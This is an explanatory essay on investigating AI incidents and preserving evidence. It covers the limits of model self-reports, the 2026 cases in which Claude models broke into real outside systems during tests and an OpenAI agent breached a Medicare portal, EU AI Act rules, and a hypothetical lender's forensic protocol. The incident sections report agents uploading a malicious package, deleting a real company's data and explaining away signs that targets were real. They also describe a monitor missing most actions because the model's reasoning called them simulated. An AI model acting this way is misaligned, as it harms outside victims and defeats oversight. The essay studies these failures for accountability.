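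So when a model mentions a hint, an investigator learns a good deal, and when it doesn't, very little. Suppose the investigator initially gives a 50% chance that a hint changed the answer. If the model mentions 25% of the hints it uses and never invents one, its silence lowers that chance only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5} \approx 43\%.$$

These hints, however, were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that when hints were complicated enough to require written working, the models nearly always showed their use of them. A long, difficult sequence of actions may therefore leave a more reliable record than a single bad choice.

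### What models can detect about themselves

Some self-reports do depend on what is happening inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model couldn't name it by rereading the conversation.

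Even at the best injection strength and in the best layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. These results are evidence that the model has some access to its own state. Opus 4.1 is now an old model, and the most capable models in the study did best, so newer ones may well do better.

In another experiment, Lindsey tested a model's account of its own intent by putting an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into its reply and asking whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. The model's answer evidently relied on a check of its internal state, and changing that state changed its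 account of what it had intended.

Training can improve self-reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between things like flats or loans according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models never saw these preferences written down. When asked how heavily they weighed each factor, their answers correlated with the true weights at about 0.5. After the models were trained to report such weights, the correlation rose to about 0.75 on new decisions. An investigator of a real incident won't have such tidy choices or known answers to check the reports against.

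### What later questioning can add

An agent's answer is most useful when somebody can check it. If the agent names a command or a file, the investigator can look for it in the logs. Lemkin needed only to try the rollback to check the agent's claim. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known what he knows now.

An admission is much weaker evidence if the agent tends to agree with accusations. Suppose it admits to deleting a file in 95% of cases where it did so, and in 60% of cases where it didn't but was asked as if it had. If the probability that it deleted the file was 50% before it was asked, an admission raises that only to 61%. Both percentages are invented, but an investigator could estimate them by asking the same question in test sessions where the logs already show what the agent did. Neutral wording should help, because a question that describes the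 offence supplies most of the details the agent needs for a confession.

An agent questioned in its original session may still have some of the context. But questioning it there also changes that context, may trigger another compaction, and can lead the agent to edit its files, so the investigator should first copy everything they can.

A new session with the same model has the same weights but no memory of the incident. Given the transcript, it can point out likely mistakes, much as another model or a programmer could. It can also help show how that model tends to behave in similar situations, subject to the problems of replay. It can't recall why the earlier session did something. If ten new sessions give the same motive, they may only share a tendency to explain things that way, just as the two digoxin immunoassays shared a weakness.

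A model modified after an incident is even further removed from the one that acted. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained GPT-4o to predict simple features of its own answers, then trained it further to change those answers. Its predictions afterwards matched the new behaviour 35% of the time and the old behaviour 22% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know how a model behaves now, but a developer who corrects a model and then asks why it acted as it did will be asking a model whose predictions about itself may already have shifted towards its corrected behaviour.

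## Two investigations of AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

Investigators can check a model's account of itself more easily when they have the original transcript and can run the same model again. Anthropic had both advantages when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The operator of an Australian Medicare website was in a much weaker position. An OpenAI agent got into the site in June 2026, and the operator learned of it from an email almost 12 weeks later.

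### What Anthropic had kept

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the evaluation organisation. Its first search had not found the incident because it missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic describes all four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the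 same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Claude may not be a reliable reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large search did find this incident, but it could still have missed incidents that weren't already known.

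The September report gives a date for only the fourth incident, January 2026. Seven months later Anthropic still had the transcript. It evidently still had the model too, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, since it could ask the model new questions. The table separates what each transcript recorded at the time from what Anthropic learned by running the models again.

| Model | Original record | Later tests |
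|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository; 15 outside systems installed it | Signs that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system; stopped after recognising a real company | Stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took and deleted a real company's user data, knowing the company was real | Mostly held back when the transcript made clear that it had no permission |
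| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after trying to abandon its task | Follow-up questions only |

### How Anthropic changed its mind

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they had stated in their reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone. In the six weeks between, it had analysed the same transcripts of the three incidents more thoroughly and run many more tests.

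In one test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 reviewed each tool result from the incident separately, without the rest of the transcript, and judged 79% to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the original model had clearly reached that conclusion for only three results, about 1%. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the model's bias. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original model was working on a task. The fresh copies also had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, which was false but gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

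A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the context. Anthropic cut the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package, edited the latest evidence, and let the model continue for five turns. When the signs that the internet was real were stronger, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. The model still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. When Anthropic inserted text stating outright that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one.

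The claim that Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence therefore rests largely on the original record, which Anthropic has published. The reruns were needed to support the claim that its stated belief made little difference to its actions, because a transcript records only one course of events.

The reruns have their own weaknesses. They begin partway through the misbehaviour, and the model tends to carry on with whatever it has been doing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when placed last in the context, but only 40% when placed three turns earlier. In the longer reruns, another Claude model also had to invent the outside systems' responses.

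Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could affect real systems. The answers varied so much that asking at only one point could have been misleading. The share acknowledging that real systems could be affected reached about 88% soon after the model chose its plan, fell to nearly zero after the first compaction, and rose to about 40% after the second.

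The evidence from inside the model is the weakest. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into plain-language descriptions, which are sometimes invented. Since activations are normally overwritten, Anthropic presumably recreated them by running the saved text through the model again. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the tool found a signal that it was real. Anthropic regards this result as only weak support for the idea that the model had unspoken doubts.

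Reruns made the internal research model's behaviour look less reassuring. In the original transcript it recognised a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of the runs would stop within about 120 actions. If a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

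Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (69% before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The judgement about ignoring signs that a target was real therefore applies to Mythos 5 and the research model, but not to Opus 4.7, which failed to check whether it had permission.

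Anthropic built simulated exercises resembling the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the software running the exercises is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The exercises also differ from the incidents in that a model that decides the internet is simulated is now correct.

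### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released by the government in November, to reconstruct what followed. The agent, an internal one without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, retrieved both public and non-public data.

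OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish investigating before it sent a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

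OpenAI evidently still had detailed records of the run, since its email listed what the agent had read and created on the server. The email also reported no sign that the agent had accessed personal information or credentials, and offered supporting evidence. It is not publicly known whether Services Australia still had its own server logs from June. Its staff confirmed on 15 September that the website had a vulnerability, which supports OpenAI's account. But they were testing the website as it stood then, so the test could not show what the agent had done in June.

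The delay put the operator's evidence at risk. Any server logs kept for only 30 or 60 days would have been deleted before the email arrived. If the flaw was open throughout those 12 weeks, somebody else could have used it and left traces that investigators might attribute to the agent.

Services Australia also added some delay. According to Bot Mutiny, the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and they did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. By 14 September they were repairing the website while investigating it. The repairs were urgent, but they would have altered the evidence unless somebody had first copied the system. Nobody has publicly identified a record that was lost this way.

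Outsiders had even less evidence. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, noted on 25 September that neither side had released the agent's activity logs. Security researchers had instead examined archived copies of the website, whose code directed visitors to an entry point that needed no login. On this evidence, the agent might simply have followed those directions.

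The archived code that Martin cites dates from April 2025, 14 months before the breach, and describes the website rather than the agent's actions. In an email that ministers released a few days later, OpenAI said the agent had created a small test file on the server and read parts of internal program files. That is hard to reconcile with only visiting a public page, though the agent could have entered through an unprotected entry point and then gone further.

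The email may not be definitive either. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts what OpenAI told the agency about credentials, unless iTnews and OpenAI use the word differently. The original logs might resolve the discrepancy.

### What the official review published

The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all of them but withheld the findings and the report. The public therefore has no official account of what the agent did or which records the investigators examined. Services Australia, which operates the affected website, was among the bodies that took part in the review.

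One recommendation is that the government consider requiring AI developers to report safety incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty to report and sets no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

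### The case for developers and the case for outsiders

The best argument for letting developers investigate is that they can run experiments nobody else can. Anthropic found that it had left out of Mythos 5's training some exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. It had doubted their quality, and its staff found the version without them more usable. Anthropic then trained a checkpoint from midway through the training with more such exercises. The checkpoint's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

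Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake, though it has not found a single root cause. An outsider with only the transcripts would not have known about that decision. Developers can also argue that it is safer for few people to have copies of the records, because they contain victims' data and working attack methods.

Critics can reply that the developer also decides where to search, when to tell the victims and what to publish. In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Developers can also be slow to notice what their agents have done. Sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said that when an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained.

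Anthropic's reversal supports both sides. Within six weeks, the company published a conclusion less favourable to its own model, which is to its credit. But in July it had mostly blamed a configuration error, and outsiders could not test that explanation until Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript in September.

Outside investigators sometimes have their own records. Martin describes how Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used a web-scanning service's public records to trace agents probing several websites in May and June. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. An outside body may also have run the test itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident involving Mythos 5 that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, after a test the institute had run. The institute presumably has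 its own transcripts, and Anthropic planned to examine them too, so each could check the other's account.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access. For the four Claude incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that lets METR read the original transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. METR can also question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

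In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. This should make it much easier for them to see original incident records. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, so its access to the records of an incident such as the Medicare breach would depend on that scope. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

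Redactions do less harm when readers know whether the missing information affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on access to internal models at four developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence.

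These agreements give evaluators access to the records, but the developer still holds them. An evaluator will not see a transcript that the developer has deleted or failed to find. METR would have received an incomplete set of Claude transcripts if Anthropic had not noticed the missing runs while compiling the set. The agreements also do not directly help the owner of a system that an agent has broken into, who still depends on the developer to say what happened.

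## What to preserve before an AI system is stopped or changed

Outside evaluators can examine only what a developer still has, so what they can learn depends heavily on what the developer does in the first hours after a failure. Article 73(6) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in full in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, requires a system's provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

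The provider must inform first, but it can then alter the system immediately, without permission or even a reply. The paragraph also doesn't require it to keep a copy of the original. The rule is weaker than the American one for aircraft, which obliges operators to preserve wreckage and recordings until investigators take custody or release them.

### Whether an emergency rollback counts

A company that rolls back to last week's version to protect its customers isn't investigating anything, so the rule, read literally, would let it do this without telling anyone. But the same paragraph requires the provider's investigation to include "corrective action", and a rollback is an obvious example.

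The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) supports the broader reading. It treats any change that could harm the authorities' assessment as an alteration that the provider must notify them about. Its examples include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, switching off monitoring tools, and modifying log files. A rollback would normally count as a software update or configuration change. The guidance is only a draft, and its list of examples ends in an ellipsis, so the final wording may differ. Still, a provider loses very little by assuming that it must report a rollback, because the message takes a minute to write and Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report.

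It is less clear when the duty begins. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or probably did, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider has to investigate to establish the cause, and may do so for up to two weeks before it reports. Article 73(6) begins "Following the reporting of a serious incident", so a provider could argue that the duty doesn't bind it until then. The later words "any investigation" suggest that the duty applies before the report too. The ambiguity is unfortunate because the most fragile evidence disappears in the first hours.

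Automatic deletion is another gap. Most of the Commission's examples are changes that somebody makes, so a provider can comply with Article 73(6) and still lose evidence every day as old logs expire.

### When the European rules apply

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it probably has little effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, which are systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and safety components of the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set out most of the duties attached to them. Those sections will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The law firm Steptoe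 notes that the regulation changes only the dates it specifically amends, so Article 73 is formally in force, but it is hard to see which systems it binds before the definition of high-risk applies.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules start, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

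The delay also affects the Act's rules on logs, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how the system functioned, and Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident. As adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for at least six months. That is much longer than the usual 30 days for API data, but a log of events need not contain the full context window. The rules also don't cover the server logs of an outside organisation that an agent breaks into, as happened to Services Australia.

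The July 2026 regulation created a power to order preservation. It puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order such a company to keep all data and documents needed to check its compliance with the Act. During an inspection, it can also copy records and seal premises. Unlike Article 73(6), this power can stop deletion, but only once the office knows there is something worth keeping.

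### Advice on what to retain

Researchers have proposed keeping more than the legal minimum. Ezell and colleagues want developers to store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. The logs should include timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and a label for the component that produced each entry. Because an incident may go unnoticed until after the default period ends, Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage from the start in riskier settings, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.

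Ezell and colleagues also ask for a change log for every new version, covering its training data, feedback and training methods, and any changes to the surrounding code. An incident report should give the exact version and, where they aren't sensitive, settings such as the temperature and random seed. Zero-retention contracts are a problem for this scheme. Ezell and colleagues would restrict who can get one, which might reduce misuse but wouldn't help an investigation into a customer who already has one.

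Even a complete activity log can omit important information. For example, a browser agent may rely on a data-sharing policy that the user or the agent accepted in an earlier session, and the later session's log won't show which of them accepted it.

Records of a repair are also evidence. In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but the public advisories omit details that would explain why the assistant complied. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the patch's change log, as well as the assistant's logs and reasoning, to judge whether the repair is adequate.

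### Which evidence disappears first

RFC 3227, an established guide to collecting evidence from computers, recommends starting with whatever will disappear soonest. The usual order is the processor's state and working memory, then disks, then removable media and archives. This ranking is called an order of volatility, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one with nine levels for AI systems.

| Level | Evidence | What an investigator can expect |
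|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory (activations, KV cache) | New work may overwrite it within a single request |
| 2 | The assembled context window | Usually lost with the request unless the system logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Recoverable only if capture is already running |
| 4 | Main memory of the serving machines | Possible to copy, hard to interpret |
| 5 | Serving logs | Easy to copy, if they exist |
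| 6 | Retrieval store | Changes whenever somebody adds, removes or re-indexes documents |
| 7 | Tool-call records and agent memory | Survive if the agent's software saves them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | Stable, but out of reach for most outsiders |
| 9 | Training data and its history | The most stable, and usually still with the original developer |

The evidence that lasts longest is often the hardest for outsiders to get. A developer may hold everything on the list. A company that uses someone else's model can typically access the middle levels, and a regulator may start with only the system's answers. The top levels are mostly lost unless someone set up logging before the incident.

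Dehghantanha and Homayoun show the effect in their hypothetical case of the financial assistant that recommends a fraudulent product. The firm using the assistant finds a suspicious document in the retrieval store, but the document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The model's provider, which has the training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. The regulator can show that the assistant gave harmful advice, but can't tell whether the cause was in the model or its inputs. An early request to the provider may therefore be more useful to outsiders than any evidence they can collect themselves.

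The nine levels reflect how quickly items typically change or disappear, but a company's deletion schedule can easily reverse the order. For example, OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, while a retrieval store that nobody edits can stay the same for a year. Investigators would do better to sort items by how long each has left.

If any order of collection would save everything, collecting whatever expires soonest first will. When there isn't time to save everything, this rule can save the wrong thing. For example, copying a machine's memory might take 40 minutes when the memory will be gone in 45, while copying the logs might take 20 minutes when they will be gone in 50. One person has time to copy only one of them, and would copy the memory under this rule. If nobody on the team can interpret a memory image, the logs are the better choice.

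Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold, "not a validated standard", because nobody has evaluated it on a set of real investigations. The recommendations by Ezell and colleagues also appear not to have been evaluated this way. A fair test would be to plant known faults in working systems and see whether teams that follow the advice find them more often than teams that don't.

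### An invented failure at a lender

The published advice and the earlier cases suggest a nine-step protocol, which is also untested. A hypothetical case shows how the steps fit together.

Suppose a lender in Lyon has built an agent that decides on small loans. It runs on the lender's own servers and uses a fine-tuned version, made by the lender, of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The agent reads each application, looks up the lending rules in a retrieval store, queries a credit bureau and sends out a decision. It is March 2028, so the Act's rules on credit scoring apply.

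The lender installs a newly trained version on Monday at 4 p.m. On Tuesday at 11 a.m. an employee edits one of the lending rules, and the store keeps no earlier copy. On Thursday at 2 p.m. a manager notices that the agent has been refusing almost every applicant from two postcodes. The European Commission's draft guidance lists credit scoring that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods as an example of a reportable infringement.

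The lender's servers delete detailed logs after 72 hours, so the new version's logs will start to be deleted at 4 p.m. The servers also restart at midnight, which clears their memory. Meanwhile, about 30 people an hour are applying for loans.

| When | Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 2.05 p.m. | 1. Contain the harm: staff take over applications, engineers pause the agent, and a manager informs the authority | More wrongful refusals |
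| 2.10 p.m. | 2. Suspend deletion, restarts and edits to the rules | Loss and alteration; inflation where deletion is uneven |
| 2.15 p.m. | 3. Capture short-lived state: open context windows, unfinished tool calls, main memory | Loss |
| 3 p.m. | 4. Copy the weights of both versions, the serving settings, the logs and the retrieval store | Loss, and alteration by later updates |
| 4.30 p.m. | 5. Hash and date the copies | Alteration that nobody could detect |
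| Friday | 6. Examine only copies | Alteration by the examiners |
| Friday to Tuesday | 7. Test the previous version alongside the new one | Mistaking an error in the test for a fault in the agent |
| Friday to Tuesday | 8. Repeat the measurements | Inflation from a few unlucky runs |
| Wednesday | 9. Record what is missing | Mistaking a loss of evidence for an absence of faults |

### Stopping the harm without switching off

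Protecting people takes priority over preserving evidence. If the lender spent 45 minutes copying memory before it stopped the agent, about 22 more people would apply in that time, and some would be wrongly refused. If an agent were doing something dangerous and cutting the power were the only quick way to stop it, the operator should do so and accept losing the evidence. But the two aims conflict less often than one might think. The lender's staff can take over within five minutes, and pausing the agent's processes stops its decisions while keeping their memory intact.

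Pausing an agent can create new artefacts. Connections to the credit bureau will time out, for example, and if somebody resumes the agent later, its logs will fill with errors unrelated to the refusals. Similar errors can appear when an operator revokes an agent's password and it keeps trying to log in. The lender should record the exact time of the pause so that nobody later counts these errors as part of the failure.

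The lender should not rush to restore the previous weights either. Doing so on Thursday afternoon would combine Monday's old version with Tuesday's edited rule, and the two have never run together. Staff can handle the applications for a few days while the lender finds out whether the combination is safe.

### Suspending deletion and copying what remains

When the agent looks up a rule, the text goes into its context window, which the lender's detailed logs record. The only surviving copies of the old rule are therefore in the logs from before 11 a.m. on Tuesday, and the last of these will expire at 11 a.m. on Friday. If the lender waited for a meeting on Friday afternoon, it would lose the old rule even though nobody had decided to delete it.

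The applicants can reasonably object to this because the logs contain their debts and salaries, and they expected the lender to delete them. The lender can limit the intrusion by keeping only the logs from the period in question, storing them separately with access for a few named people, and setting a deletion date. The lender also needs the total number of decisions, because a rate calculated from selectively kept records can be far too high. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and giving fuller ones to investigators who need them.

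Other organisations hold some of the short-lived evidence. The lender can save the replies it got from the credit bureau, but only the bureau knows whether it changed its data that week, so the lender should ask the bureau on Thursday to keep its records. The agent doesn't learn while it runs, so investigators don't need to recover its weights from memory, as they might have to for a model that learns on a car or phone.

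The serving settings take up almost no space and are easy to forget. They include the temperature, the software versions, the type of chip, the batch sizes and the routing between servers. Anthropic's faults in 2025 were all in this part of the system.

The cost of storage is a weak reason not to preserve a model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so two versions take up 280 gigabytes. Storing them costs less than $6 a month at an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte per month. Engineers' and lawyers' time will cost far more. Storing complete logs of a busy service also costs more, which is one reason Ezell and colleagues propose keeping them for a limited period by default.

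Theft is a more serious worry. Somebody could steal any stored copy of a model, and a version that failed may be more dangerous than its replacement. Theft matters little to the lender, whose model is mostly public, but a great deal to a company like OpenAI. The developer can keep the file encrypted and offline, and give outsiders only its hash. Investigators who need to run the model can do so on the developer's premises or through a special API, both of which Ezell and colleagues recommend. Outsiders could use the hash to detect whether the developer later produced a different file, but the developer could still delete the original, so the regulator would still need the power to order retention.

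### Proving which version acted

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but someone could have altered the file before then. If an employee quietly corrected the lending rule on Thursday night and the lender hashed its files on Friday, the hashes would match the corrected version. So the lender computes the hashes on Thursday afternoon and immediately sends them to an outside lawyer, who can later confirm the date.

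The lender also starts a chain of custody for each copy, beginning with who made it and how. Without one, a disk labelled "agent backup, final" would be poor evidence, much like the gauzes in the de Berk case. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider chain of custody unsolved for evidence that keeps changing, such as a retrieval store, because a copy records only one moment. For example, the lender's copy from Thursday doesn't show what the store contained on Monday.

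None of this proves that the preserved version made a particular decision. To prove that, the lender would need version attestation, set up before the failure. For example, the serving software could add a signed, dated entry to the log of every decision, with the hashes of the weights, rules and settings in use. If the refusal letter included the same hashes, an applicant could later insist that the lender test that exact version.

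The lender could still sign a false entry, but it would have to do so at the time of the decision, before it knew which decisions anyone would question. This makes fraud much harder than if the lender could write the entry after a complaint. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe attestation as a missing capability and note that the AI Act points towards it without defining it.

If the lender had used another company's model, it could not have copied the weights. It would have to ask the provider on Thursday to preserve the version it was using, and save every request identifier it had, which providers can use to find their own logs. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft guidance, says that a deployer should inform the provider of a serious incident within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't respond within 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer, which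 would then have to investigate without access to the model's weights.

### Testing the copies

The examiners work only on copies and disconnect them from the network so that the agent doesn't send real people a second refusal. Disconnecting them creates a small artefact, because the agent can no longer query the credit bureau and the examiners have to give it the bureau's recorded replies. If the agent sends a query that it didn't send the first time, the examiners have no recorded reply and should note this instead of inventing one.

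They then take 400 saved applications from the two postcodes and run them through both versions of the model, with both versions of the rule. Suppose these are the shares that the agent refuses:

| | Old rule | Edited rule |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 21% | 24% |
| New version | 22% | 91% |

The refusals come from combining the new version with the edited rule. The new version causes none with the old rule, and the edited rule causes almost none with the previous version. OpenAI suspected that the changes in its GPT-4o update also caused problems in combination.

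If the lender had lost either the logs or the previous weights, it would have reached a different conclusion, even though its remaining measurements were correct. If it had let the logs expire, it would have had only the right-hand column, where the refusal rate rises from 24% to 91% with the new version, and would have blamed the training. If it had kept the logs but overwritten the previous weights, it would have had only the bottom row and would have blamed the employee who edited the rule.

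The previous version can also be used to check the test itself. If the lender's monthly figures show that it refused 20% of applicants from these postcodes before Monday, and the previous version refuses 21% in the test, the set-up seems sound. If the previous version refused 60%, something in the laboratory would be producing refusals, and the 91% would be suspect too. This check works only if the previous version was good. A version is usually called "known-good" because nobody has complained about it, and it may have the same fault in a milder form. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include comparison with a known-good version among the methods available to developers, but they treat the results as indicators, not automatic proof of a cause.

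Repetition shows which differences are real. For a rate of 22% measured on 400 applications, the margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{400}} \approx 0.04,$$

or four percentage points either way. The three low figures could therefore differ by chance, while the 91% clearly does not. The examiners run each application five times in each of the four set-ups, 8,000 runs in total, because the agent may not decide the same way twice. If it does always decide the same way, the extra runs add nothing, and only more applications would narrow the margin. The examiners also choose the applications before they see any results, so that they can't search for a group that the agent nearly always refuses.

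### Recording what is missing

In its final report, the lender should list the evidence it doesn't have and explain why. The detailed logs from before 2.10 p.m. on Monday had expired before anybody noticed a problem. The servers never recorded which applications they had processed together, so the examiners can't repeat the exact arithmetic of any one decision. Nobody saved the activations. If the credit bureau refuses to share its records, the lender should include that too.

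The reason a record is missing affects what a reader can infer from its absence. If the record never existed, the system may have been badly designed. Scheduled deletion before the discovery is usually innocent, but deletion on Thursday evening would need an explanation. If somebody is withholding the record, a court or regulator may be able to obtain it. Without a list of missing records, a reader who finds no sign of refusals before Monday afternoon could conclude that there were none, even though the detailed logs for that period no longer exist.
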